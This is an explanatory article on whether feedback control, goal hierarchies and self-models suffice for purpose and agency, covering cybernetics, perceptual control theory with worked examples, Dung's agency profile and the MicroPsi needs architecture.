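# Whether self-models and goal hierarchies are enough for purposes and agency in artificial systems

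## What purposes, goals and agency are, and what is said to suffice for them

Agency, in philosophy and the sciences of mind, is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of a goal. Adult humans are the standard case. Biologists disagree about how simple an organism can be and still have agency, and engineers now use the word "agent" for software that buys cinema tickets or writes programs on a user's behalf. These uses may not have much in common. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium in Montreal in May 2026 at which philosophers and AI researchers asked whether they meant the same thing by the word, and still disagreed at the end.

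One tradition explains purposes and agency in terms of control engineering. It descends from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. Three founders of cybernetics argued in 1943 that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The strongest claim in this tradition, here called the sufficiency claim, is that three ingredients are together enough for agency: regulation around set points (values that a control system acts to keep or reach), a hierarchy in which higher goals set, rank or suspend lower ones, and a self-model that the system uses in control.

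The article *Agency* (2024) comes close to the view that a self-model and a goal hierarchy are enough for purposes and agency. It represents action as nested control systems in which negative feedback reduces departures from set points and higher modules determine the set points of lower ones. The Self is at the top, and the article equates it with the brain's model of the agent. But the article also gives roles to emotion, the conscious simulation of plans, and positive feedback that holds attention on a goal, and a critic could say that these account for agency instead.

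If self-models and goal hierarchies are enough for purposes and agency, an engineer could build an agent from parts that already exist, and an inspector could tell an agent from a tool by reading the design. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung connects agency with the debates over whether some AI systems matter morally for their own sake and whether some would seek power at human expense. He grants that both connections are controversial.

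### One feedback loop, and what each addition brings

When a room is at 17 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20, the 3-degree difference switches on a heater. If the heater adds 1.5 degrees every ten minutes and the walls leak 0.5, the room warms by one degree every ten minutes and reaches 20 after half an hour. (Real rooms leak heat faster as they get warmer, but constant rates simplify the arithmetic.) The heater then goes off, and it comes back on when the room cools below 20. To hold the room near 20, it runs for about twenty minutes in each hour.

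Now someone opens a window, and the leak rises to 1.2 degrees every ten minutes. Warming the room from 17 to 20 takes a hundred minutes, and holding it at 20 keeps the heater on for forty-eight minutes in the hour. The thermostat makes this correction without representing the window. Its comparator takes the difference between the reading and the set point and sends an error signal, which is enough to drive the correction. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes the regulation of blood pressure and body temperature in the same terms. If the window opens wider and the leak reaches 2 degrees, the heater runs without pause and the room still loses half a degree every ten minutes. Feedback determines the direction of the correction but doesn't guarantee that it is large enough.

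If the heater draws on a battery that has a set point of 80 per cent charge but is at 40 per cent this evening, the system has two drives, internal signals that grow as a regulated variable departs from its set point. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) gives the general form as a vector *x* of internal variables, a vector *x\** of set points, and a drive that falls as *x* approaches *x\**. Here *x* is (17, 40) and *x\** is (20, 80). The system now responds to more than one need, but heating brings the temperature closer to its set point while draining the battery, and nothing yet determines how many points of charge a degree is worth. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) finds a similar omission in earlier accounts of agency, which don't specify which of several possible targets should become active.

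A higher level can settle the conflict by rule. Suppose it lowers the room's set point from 20 to 16 degrees when the charge drops to 25 per cent. The heater uses 5 percentage points of charge every ten minutes, so with the window open it runs for half an hour, gets the room to 17.9 degrees and stops. The lower loop works exactly as before, with a different target. A goal hierarchy thus lets one mechanism serve different ends on different occasions.

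Every correction so far responds to a difference that already exists. The blogger wahal imagines a thermostat that predicts, choosing among several possible temperature paths to minimise the sum of its future deviations. In the house, a forecast would show that reaching 20 degrees takes 50 points of charge with the window open, when only 40 remain, and 15 with it shut. The system can then wait for someone to shut the window without first running the battery down. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the term "agency" for roughly this stage. It puts the thermostat at the bottom, reflex systems with a simple internal model above it, and agents at the level where a system models the world, compares the consequences of alternative actions and selects the one that best advances its goals.

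The remaining ingredient is the self-model, a representation within the system of its own body, states or decision-making. Suppose the heater has aged and now adds only 1 degree every ten minutes. The room fails to warm, and a system that models only the room will conclude that the window has been opened wider. A system that also models its own heater can test it. It finds that the room loses 1.2 degrees in ten minutes with the heater off and 0.2 degrees with it on, and infers that the heater is at fault because it adds only 1 degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, cite a principle of control theory that an effective regulator needs a model of the process it regulates and of its own capacity to affect that process. They think neural networks can in principle acquire such self-models while remaining well short of full self-consciousness.

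The order of these steps is partly a matter of convenience. In *MicroPsi*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2015) adds the self-model before the anticipation of the future, although he defines an agent as a control system for future states. A record of heater output is also much simpler than the Self in *Agency*, which models the whole system as the one that acts.

### Goals, purposes and functions

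A goal is the state of affairs toward which a system's organisation steers its behaviour. A purpose is the need or further goal that the goal serves. A function is what a part or an activity contributes to the system that contains it. In a house with the thermostat set to 20 degrees, that temperature is the goal, the occupants' comfort is the purpose, and the thermostat's bimetallic strip has the function of gauging temperature (an example from Tugby's *Teleology*). The literature doesn't always use the terms this way. The biologist Ernst Mayr, for example, reserved "purposive" for behaviour guided by a mental representation of the goal.

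Purposes, goals and agency do not always occur together. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity. Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Freshwater plankton rise and sink in the water over the day, and an experimenter can use artificial lamps to show that they are tracking light intensity. The philosopher Larry Wright took the function of this behaviour to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects him, saying that escape from predators is the more likely benefit, but agrees that selection can favour a behaviour for something that merely accompanies its goal.

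On the ordinary scientific view, rivers have no goals. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) contrasts a river's course, which isn't caused by a wish to reach the sea, with a trip to the refrigerator, which is caused partly by the goal of getting food. For harder cases, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed a test with two criteria, plasticity (the system can reach the end state from many starting points and by different routes) and persistence (it makes internal adjustments that keep it on course when something disturbs it). A thermostat meets both. A marble in a bowl might seem to as well, since it comes to rest at the bottom from wherever it starts. Nagel added a further condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure.

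Purpose is what the thermostat seems to lack most, because the need its goal serves lies outside it. The same is true of controllers inside living bodies. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* observes that the goal state is not a need for the controller, which is only a part of the organism. In *A computational model of affects* (2008), by contrast, every goal goes back to a primary need of the agent that has it. Adding layers of control to the house would give the lower goals higher goals to serve, but the chain of purposes has to end somewhere, and here it ends with the occupants.

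### Three grades of agency

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told the Montreal symposium that people should ask about particular capacities of AI systems instead of whether the systems are "really" agents. According to Facal's summary, he distinguishes three levels of agency. Minimal agency is adaptive, goal-directed interaction with an environment, and requires no beliefs. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent acts on representations of how things are and how they should be. Sebo calls the highest level rational agency, but "reflective" is a clearer word because the defining feature is the ability to assess one's own desires and act on that assessment.

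The claim of sufficiency is therefore at least three claims of very different strength. For minimal agency, self-models and goal hierarchies look like more than enough. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny agency to a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout and checks for dust.

The dispute over intentional agency is about whether a system with a set point and a model of the room thereby has a desire and a belief. Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the symposium, proposed criteria that such a system might meet. An agent must have representations of the world, motivational states such as goals, and the capacity to act in light of both. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi replied, in effect, that behaving like an agent is no evidence of the underlying mental states, and that present language models have no beliefs,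 desires or intentions at all.

Reflective agency is even harder to derive from the three ingredients. A self-model could record that the battery drive now outranks the temperature drive, but nothing in the definition of a self-model includes the ability to judge whether the battery drive should come first.

### Agency as a profile

Dung describes a system's agency as a point in a five-dimensional space rather than a position on a single scale, and holds that the informative question is where that point lies.

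| Dimension | Less demanding form | More demanding form | A plain thermostat, on these definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states in many situations and holds them against disturbance | Works out the expected value of actions from the value of their outcomes | Less demanding form only |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Learns, and can develop goals that its designer did not intend | Less demanding form only |
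| Efficacy | Acts on an environment while a human supervises | Achieves its goals in the physical world with no human help or monitoring | High, within one room |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching as means to later ones | Makes coherent plans over long periods | None |
| Intentionality (acting for reasons) | Has beliefs that combine flexibly with different motives | Reflects on its reasons as reasons and endorses or rejects them | None |

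One form of goal-directedness is habitual control, in which a system learns which actions are rewarded in which situations and repeats them. The other is goal-directed control, in which the system represents outcomes and their value separately from actions. Experimenters distinguish the two in animals by devaluing an outcome, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill of the reward, and testing whether the animal performs the action less without new training.

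Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent and cannot score on the other four dimensions. Those four are conceptually independent of one another. One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so many pairs of systems cannot be ranked overall. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores high on every dimension except efficacy, on which a thermostat scores higher. A yes-or-no threshold hides this difference, and so would a single scale, because it would have to average the scores.

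The profile splits the sufficiency claim into five claims but doesn't remove it. It also keeps a minimum threshold that systems meet easily, because for Dung a system has minimal goals when crediting it with them helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Much depends on which dimensions are chosen. Dung's list has no separate dimension for self-modelling, which enters mainly through reflection on reasons. Chai and Railton, who also describe agents by profile, list seven capacities, the first of which already includes representing the system's own state.

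### Necessary, sufficient, and whose goals

Arguments in this area tend to conflate three questions, including whether the structure is necessary for agency and whether it is sufficient. A single agent without the structure would show that it is not necessary. If Dung is right that bacteria have goals, they show this for minimal agency, since they can avoid a noxious chemical without a self-model. To refute sufficiency, a critic needs a system that has all three ingredients and still is not an agent. The fully equipped house is a candidate for anyone who finds it absurd to call a heating system an agent. In his own proposal, Dung suggests that beliefs together with reflection on one's reasons are sufficient for intentional agency, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

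The remaining question is whose goals they are. An intrinsic goal belongs to the system itself, whatever caused the system to have it. The system has a derived goal only because a designer, user or observer assigns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* traces a related contrast to Plato, for whom living things aim at a good outside them, and Aristotle, for whom the aim is internal to the organism. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, applies a similar contrast to machines, arguing that a programmed robot has only "pseudo-agency" because its designer imposes the goal. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre similarly argued in Montreal that AI agents interact and adapt but do not direct themselves.

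Both arguments depend on the premise that a goal with an outside cause cannot be the system's own. Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whom biology and upbringing also shape. Chai and Railton agree that people specify most of the goals of present AI systems, but add that the general idea of agency does not require this. Someone could also accept that the house is a minimal agent and still insist that all its goals are derived, so deciding what suffices for agency does not settle whether a system's goals are its own.

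### The rival views

Cyberneticists hold that negative feedback toward an end state is enough for purpose. Bach and others who build cognitive architectures also require needs, goals that serve those needs, and a model of the system itself. For Daniel Dennett and other interpretivists, an agent is whatever we predict and explain best by treating it as one. Those who ground agency in life, such as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde in *Defining Agency* (2009), hold that outcomes can be good or bad only for a system that keeps itself in existence. Others tie agency to experience because they think nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. Christine Korsgaard and others reserve full agency for beings that can step back from their desires and endorse or reject them. Some critics would grant an artificial system all of these capacities and still deny that it acts for itself if somebody else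 chose its goals.

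## The view that feedback control is enough for purpose

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on machines for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Such a machine must keep correcting its aim as the target moves, and they came to think that animals and people do much the same. They wrote a short paper on the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They proposed that science could keep the concept of purpose by defining it through what an object does, regardless of what the object is made of or how it works inside.

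### The classification of 1943

In the paper, behaviour is any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an outside observer can detect. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

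Purposeful behaviour divides again by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun. A machine built to hit a lamp but with no light sensor can't correct its path by the lamp's light either. Where signals from the goal do steer the movement, the behaviour is "teleological", and it may also be predictive. An amoeba just follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, which the paper calls second-order prediction.

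A clock has no purpose on this scheme, although its maker had one. It moves in an orderly way, but not toward any final condition. A gun serves the purpose of whoever fires it, but it fires just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, steers by its target's position, so reaching the target is part of how the machine works. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". They mean less by this than the term "intrinsic goal" suggests, since a navy gave the torpedo its target.

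The verdict on clocks applies to the clock as a whole and may not hold for its parts. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces feedback devices back to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock needed a steady flow, so he kept the water in its tank at a constant level with a mechanism much like the float valve in a modern toilet. That level was an end state for the tank, although the clock as a whole had none.

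Scientists distrusted the word "teleology" because it seemed to require a final cause, a later event that brings about an earlier one. The 1943 paper uses the word more narrowly, for behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the state interpreted as its purpose. The present error produces the correction, so no later event has to cause it. The definition also suggested a hypothesis about the brain. A machine that overcorrects swings past its target, corrects too far the other way, and oscillates more and more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do this when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, so the paper proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

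The paper is inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It describes some purposeful behaviour, such as the snake's strike, as free of feedback, but also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" both for the signal from the prey that sets off the strike and for the continuous correction that alone makes behaviour teleological. The claim that feedback control is enough for purpose depends only on the teleological class, in which an error keeps steering the system toward an end state.

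### The car that follows a man

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions admitted far too much (Taylor, 1950, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*). He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object is behaving when other things move around it. The 1943 paper also never defines "correlation", so he took the word in its ordinary sense of some mutual relationship. In that sense, a clockwork toy that crosses the floor and stops at the wall ends in a definite correlation with the wall, and an observer could call the wall its goal. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly referring to some person's purposes.

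Requiring feedback rules out the toy, which would run along the same line if someone moved the wall. It is less helpful for deciding which goal a system has. A torpedo that homes on engine noise reduces its distance from the noise, the engine and the ship, and only someone who knows what torpedoes are for will pick the ship as its goal. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, notes that critics such as Taylor mainly attacked the treatment of the system as a black box and the use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds.

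Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a system of mechanical sense organs and controls was driving it, and evidently expected the answer "none". If the car swerves whenever the man does, a bystander can tell its purpose without seeing what is driving it. Nahas reports that they insisted purpose must be recognisable from the act, not from speculation about the structure of whatever is acting. They also widened the scheme to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as a compass needle turning north, which probably did not reassure anyone who already thought the scheme too wide.

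The example shows that the same description can fit what a person and a machine do on the road, but it is much less clear that they have the same purpose. The driver may want to kill the man, or may only want to frighten him and intend to brake at the last moment, and the chase looks the same until then. What the driver would do if the man turned out to be a stranger also depends on the purpose of the chase. The swerving is good evidence of a goal, but that goal might serve any of several purposes or, in the machine's case, no purpose of its own.

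In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties, and he accepted the complaint that he had offered no account of purpose himself. The account he then gave requires a desire for some outcome and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He meant both words broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also remarked that agents do not have to observe their own behaviour to know their purposes. This counts against defining purpose by what observers can see, but not against the idea that feedback mechanisms produce purposes.

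He also pointed out that the thesis was old, since the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* starts from a definition of purposive action as action that occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects. As Nahas recounts, Perry hesitated over the thermostat because its response does complement the change in the room, but claiming that the response occurs in order to complement it adds nothing. Perry found a better case for talk of means and ends in learning. When an animal tries one action after another, a higher propensity keeps the trials going and defines what will count as success. The animal adopts particular actions because they suit that propensity, so its behavior already involves a hierarchy of two levels.

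### A search for something that does not exist

Perry also noticed a problem for any definition in terms of a goal object. Someone hunting for a pin is not responding to a particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is no pin in the house. The philosopher Israel Scheffler took up this problem of the missing goal object in his 1959 criticism of the cybernetic definition. In the 1943 paper, a goal is a relation to another object or event, and signals from the goal steer teleological behaviour. A pin that doesn't exist sends no signals and stands in no relations. Taken strictly, the definition implies that the hunt has no goal, although it is plainly purposeful. Appealing to the future finding of the pin doesn't help, because the pin is never found.

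The obvious repair is to put the goal inside the system, as *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* does by identifying it with the set point. The house in the previous section, with its window open, heated toward 20 degrees without getting there, and only the thermostat's setting had to exist for this to happen. Likewise, the person hunting for the pin has an internal standard for what seeing one would be like, and keeps hunting as long as nothing matches it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes the related point that past experience, not a future event, guides a search for misplaced car keys.

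An internal set point therefore explains how a search can start and continue even when there is no object to find, but it does not explain how the searcher decides where to look. A thermostat's error has a size and a sign, and the sign determines whether the heater goes on. The searcher's error, "no pin here", is the same under the sofa as on the shelf, so it gives no direction. To search better than at random, the person also needs a model of where pins tend to end up. The account must also explain what makes the internal standard a standard for pins and not for small shiny things in general. A thermostat's set point is a temperature because its sensor responds to temperature, but in this house there is no pin for the searcher's eyes to respond to. The missing pin raises a problem about representation, and the dispute over intentional agency depends on the same problem.

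Rosenblueth and Wiener would have been unwilling to accept this repair, because once the goal is inside the system, an observer has to infer it, and purpose is no longer simply a feature of the act.

### Controlling what is perceived

William T. Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer who worked on a feedback theory of human behaviour from the 1950s, located purpose inside the organism. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that cybernetics had little effect on psychology partly because of how Wiener had drawn the set point in a diagram. Wiener drew it as an arrow labelled "input", as engineers do because people buy controllers in order to adjust them. Psychologists read the arrow as a stimulus. Powers argued that an organism's internal processes determine its set point and that nobody can adjust it directly from outside. He called this internal set point a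 "reference signal" and gave "purpose" as another name for it.

Two equations describe the simplest loop:

p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

Here *p* is the perceived variable, *o* is the effect of the system's output on it, *d* is the combined effect of everything else, *r* is the set point, and *G* is the gain, or output per unit of error. Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

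With a gain of 100, a set point of 20 and a disturbance of −5, *p* is 1,995/101, or about 19.75, and the output is about 24.75. Without the disturbance *p* would have been 19.80, so a push of 5 units has moved the variable by only 0.05, because the output rises to offset the rest. Halving *G* to 50 lowers *p* only to 19.51. Harold Black of Bell Laboratories relied on the same property in 1927, when he designed telephone amplifiers that would perform steadily on the ocean floor while their vacuum tubes aged.

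The loop settles at these values, but it has to reach them gradually. If stimulus and response took turns, starting with *p* at −5, the output would jump to 2,500, which would send *p* to 2,495 and the next output to −247,500. Powers avoids this by letting the output move only a fraction of the way toward its computed value at each step. For a gain of 100, the best fraction is 1/101, which takes the output straight to 24.75. With a somewhat larger fraction, the loop overshoots before settling, but above 2/101 the swings grow without limit, like those of the cerebellar patient's hand.

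To test whether people behave like such a loop, Powers gave practised subjects a control stick and a screen showing a short bar of light that could move up and down. They had to hold the bar level with a row of dots for a minute. Sixty times a second, a computer set the bar's position to the sum of the stick's position and a smoothly varying random disturbance that the subject could not see. The bar typically stayed within about 2 per cent of the full scale, measured as a root mean square. The stick mirrored the disturbance, with a correlation normally above 0.99 in magnitude, while the correlation between the stick and the bar was normally below 0.1. Simulations that fitted the data had a loop gain of at least 30. These figures are hard to explain by treating the bar as a stimulus and the stick's movement as a response, because the disturbance could reach the subject only through the bar,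 and the bar's movements were almost unrelated to the hand's.

A version with four bars bears more directly on purpose. The stick moved all four at once, each bar had its own disturbance, and the subject chose one to hold still. An observer could identify that bar because it varied far less than expected from the combined effects of the stick and its disturbance. Covering it with cardboard ended the control, but covering the others did not. An experimenter can therefore use this test to recover an internal goal from outside, which partly answers the worry that such goals are merely inferred. The test would not help with the pin, because nobody can disturb the position of an absent pin. The stick could control any one of at least 16 features of the display, including the gap between two bars and the alignment of three. Neither the apparatus nor the stick determined which one, so Powers concluded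 that the person did.

The same algebra applies to some animal experiments. Suppose a rat's set point is two food pellets a minute and each pellet takes ten presses of a lever. The rat should press 20 times a minute, or 40 times if each pellet takes twenty presses. If each pellet still takes ten presses but the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should press only ten times a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop. According to Powers, experimenters do see pressing speed up as the number of presses per pellet rises and stop when enough food is free, although he concedes that the prediction would fail on very demanding schedules.

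These experiments are good evidence that trained people act as high-gain feedback controllers in a tracking task, though Powers presented them as demonstrations of principle and reported typical runs without giving the number of subjects. They are weaker evidence that being such a controller is enough for purpose, because every subject was a person who had understood a request and agreed to it. In one variant, a three-level computer model produced results indistinguishable from a real subject's, apart from the first move. Readers will conclude that the model also had a purpose if they already think control is purpose, and otherwise that the tracking record leaves something out.

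### Loops that set the goals of other loops

People reach the same end by very different means. Byte (1979), a computing magazine, gives the example of a programmer who starts writing a subroutine by typing, then buys an input device and continues by speaking the letters into a microphone. Byte uses this example to raise the question of how he can still be doing the same thing, writing the subroutine, when his muscles and movements are different.

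Powers's answer was a hierarchy in which the output of one loop is the set point of the loop below. Suppose a car has drifted half a metre to the left of the middle of its lane. A higher loop senses the car's position and outputs a target heading of 4 degrees towards the middle for each metre of error, so the target is now 2 degrees to the right. The lower loop senses the heading and turns the wheel until the car points that way. The target falls to 1 degree when the car is a quarter of a metre from the middle, and to zero when the car reaches it. If a gust swings the nose of the car to the left, the lower loop turns the wheel further to the right, and the car's position barely changes. The higher loop never specifies an angle for the wheel, let alone a muscle contraction.

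This arrangement gives each goal a purpose in the sense of the previous section, because the heading serves the position in the lane, which serves the journey. It is also more flexible than the rule that lowered the room's target when the battery ran down, because the higher loop continuously adjusts the lower one. According to perceptual control theory, as Powers's followers call the whole account, purpose requires nothing further. Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* describes the theory as explaining everyday notions of purpose with a hierarchy of negative-feedback systems.

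### Conflict and reorganisation

Trouble arises when two loops control the same variable with different targets. Let both have a gain of 100, with set points of 10 and 20, and let no disturbance act. The variable is the sum of the two outputs:

p = 100(10 − p) + 100(20 − p)

This gives *p* = 3,000/201, or about 14.9. The first loop's output is then about −493 and the second's about +507. Neither loop reaches its set point, and nearly all of each loop's output cancels the other's. Had both set points been 15, *p* would have settled at the same 14.9 with outputs of about 7.5 each. Raising the gains to 1,000 worsens the conflict, because *p* stays near 15 while the outputs become roughly ten times as large.

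The conflict also makes the test for finding a goal from outside unreliable. If someone pushes the variable down by 5, it moves only from 14.93 to 14.90, so an experimenter would conclude that it is under tight control with a goal of about 15, though neither loop has that goal. Steady resistance to disturbance shows that something is under control, but it can mislead an observer about the goal of the system or any of its parts.

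A higher loop that sets both targets can end the conflict by changing one of them. If the conflicting loops are at the top, no such loop exists. A controller that combined both errors into a common measure of drive could settle near 15 with far less effort, though it would be pursuing a compromise. For conflicts that the hierarchy can't resolve, Powers proposed reorganisation. In his theory, a separate process monitors variables that matter to the organism's survival, such as its body chemistry. While these stay away from their set points, the process randomly changes the control loops' connections, their gains or what they perceive. When the errors in these vital variables shrink, the changes slow down or stop, and the loops keep their current arrangement.

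This idea goes back to the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s. Nahas describes it as a model of adaptation and learning and notes that Ashby named it after the physiologist Walter Cannon's concept of homeostasis. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet whose position determined the current the unit sent to the others, so a movement in any unit disturbed all of them. If a magnet left its permitted range, a stepping switch moved that unit to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had drawn at random, and the switching continued until all four magnets stayed within range. When Ashby reversed a connection, the machine switched settings again until it reached a stable arrangement, without instructions specifying which one. Four units have 390,625 combinations of settings and eight would have about 150 billion, so blind search of this kind soon becomes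 very slow unless a system can change one part while leaving the others alone.

Reorganisation might resolve the conflict between the two loops by moving the second set point from 20 to 11. The variable would then settle at about 10.4, and the outputs would fall to −45 and +55, a tenth of what they were. Reorganisation could just as well reduce the second loop's gain to zero, leaving the first loop to hold the variable at 9.9. Both changes end most of the waste, but moving the set point only modifies the second loop's goal, whereas reducing the gain to zero removes it. If the second loop had been controlling something the organism needed, removing its goal would eventually push a vital variable off its set point and restart reorganisation. Reorganisation can select between goals only by their effects on the vital variables, whose set points it does not change.

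### What sets the highest set points

A higher loop supplies each set point in the hierarchy, except those at the top. Powers held that an organism's set points come from within it. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* contrasts a cruise control, which has buttons for a faster or slower speed, with a human driver, who has no such buttons. If a passenger asks the driver to slow down, the driver may comply or may speed up to annoy the passenger.

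The comparison concerns who can change a set point, not where the set point came from. If someone set a thermostat to 20 degrees, glued the dial and sealed the case, nobody could adjust it from outside, but it would be odd to say that this gave the thermostat a purpose. In Powers's theory, an organism also doesn't choose the set points for its vital variables, but inherits them. So if human purposes rest on inherited set points, the fact that a thermostat's set point has an outside cause is not enough to show that the thermostat lacks a purpose.

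Nahas reports two suggestions about what is missing. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem emphasised that living things respond to challenges by creating new set points. The homeostat also found new settings, but it kept the limits that Ashby had given its magnets. Hans Jonas objected that a machine of this kind serves a purpose without having one, and looked for the source of purpose in an organism's need to keep itself alive. Because *r* is given in the equations of control, they are compatible with either view, and with the view that any source will do.

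## The view that needs, purposes and a self-model make an agent

In Powers's hierarchy, the chain of set points ends with ones that the organism inherits, such as those for its body chemistry. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner started with inherited needs like these. His Psi theory, published in 1999, treats perception, planning and emotion as means of keeping a small, fixed set of needs satisfied. Dörner and his colleagues also programmed a simulated creature with such needs. In *Das Leben von Ψ*, Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe its world as 45 places, each with a different combination of features such as a pond or a cave, a wood or a single conifer, and a bush that may carry hazelnuts. The creature sees them only in black and white.

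Since 2003 Bach has developed the theory in MicroPsi, a software architecture for agents with several needs, and in interviews he has added an account of purposes and the self. Together they are probably the strongest current case for the sufficiency claim, because they explain where goals come from, what they are for, and why a controller would come to represent itself. The case is less developed for the self, which Bach has discussed mostly in conversation, than for needs, which are modeled in equations and running programs.

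### Needs, urges and goals

Each need in MicroPsi is a variable with a target value. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach calls the signal that represents the distance from the target an "urge", which earlier sections called a drive. Four other numbers describe each need: its weight (its importance relative to other needs), its gain (how much a success satisfies it), its loss (how much a setback frustrates it), and its decay (how fast it drifts from its target when nothing happens). Because of decay, the agent can't satisfy its needs once and then stop.

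Pleasure and distress signals reflect changes in how well a need is met, regardless of its current level. If the target water level is 1, an agent whose level rises from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a pleasure signal while it is still thirsty. Another whose level drops from 0.9 to 0.7 gets a distress signal, although it has more water than the first.

These signals drive learning. When pleasure follows a drink at the pond, the agent links the urge for water to the pond, which becomes a goal. A situation that brings distress becomes one to avoid. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016), the link also spreads backwards through the agent's record of recent events, so the path to the pond gains value and can serve as a plan. Every goal is tied to at least one need. The designer fixes the needs in advance, but the goals vary with experience, so two agents with identical needs may end up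 with quite different goals.

| Group | Need | What satisfies it | What frustrates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Food | Eating | Time without food |
| Physiological | Water | Drinking | Time without water |
| Physiological | Physical integrity | Healing | Injury |
| Social | Affiliation | Acceptance or affection from others | Rejection or reproach |
| Social | Internal legitimacy | Keeping to norms the agent has internalised | Breaking them |
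| Cognitive | Competence | Completing a task, acquiring a skill | Failure |
| Cognitive | Uncertainty reduction | Identifying an object, or a fulfilled expectation, even a bad one | Unknown objects and events |
| Cognitive | Aesthetics | Better-ordered representations, and certain stimuli such as landscapes | Disgust |

Dörner's five basic needs are sex, affiliation, certainty, competence, and a group of existential needs that covers hunger, thirst and pain. Bach acknowledged in 2012 that the social needs were incomplete because they left out sex. Later versions of MicroPsi add nurturing, status and justice, among others. Nothing in the theory determines when the list is complete, and if a theorist can add a need whenever some behaviour doesn't fit, no behaviour can count against the theory.

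The psychological evidence is suggestive at best. In a study by Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018), *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, 106 people could try to win money by testing either a solution they had developed themselves or an alternative that was more likely to win. Most stuck with their own. Domeier and colleagues attribute this to psychological needs, especially the need for competence, and compare it to a student who gets stuck on a research paper and washes the dishes instead, because that at least feels effective. But people might also keep their own solution because they dislike waste, as earlier researchers have suggested for similar results, and we can't tell from the choice alone which explanation is right.

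*The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* finds the same needs in the remarks of someone thinking aloud while trying to stop forest fires. When the person wonders how the helicopters pick up water, the paper takes this as a sign of the need for certainty. That reading is natural, but it applies the theory's categories without testing them. MicroPsi has had little testing against human behaviour. In one demonstration, its developers annotated videos of actors with events such as a success or a rejection, and the model produced plausible emotional responses in real time. They did not claim that this showed the model was psychologically accurate.

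### How one motive wins

An agent can't go to the pond and the hazel bush at the same time. In his lecture slides, Bach says that which motive becomes the agent's intention depends on the relative strength of the urge, opportunity, the expected probability of success, and a selection threshold. He gives no formula for combining them.

Suppose the agent's urge for food is 0.6, with a 0.3 probability of finding it, and its urge for water is 0.5, with a 0.8 probability of finding it. If only the strongest urge counted, the agent would look for food. The simplest way to include the chance of success is to multiply each urge by its probability, which gives 0.18 for food and 0.40 for water, so the agent goes to the pond. Multiplication is an assumption here, but MicroPsi uses it in a related calculation. It calculates the pleasure of anticipating a good event by multiplying the expected reward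 by the agent's certainty that the event will happen and by its skill at benefiting from it, and the result is smaller for events further in the future. With similar discounting, the agent might choose a nearby hazel bush over a pond three hours away.

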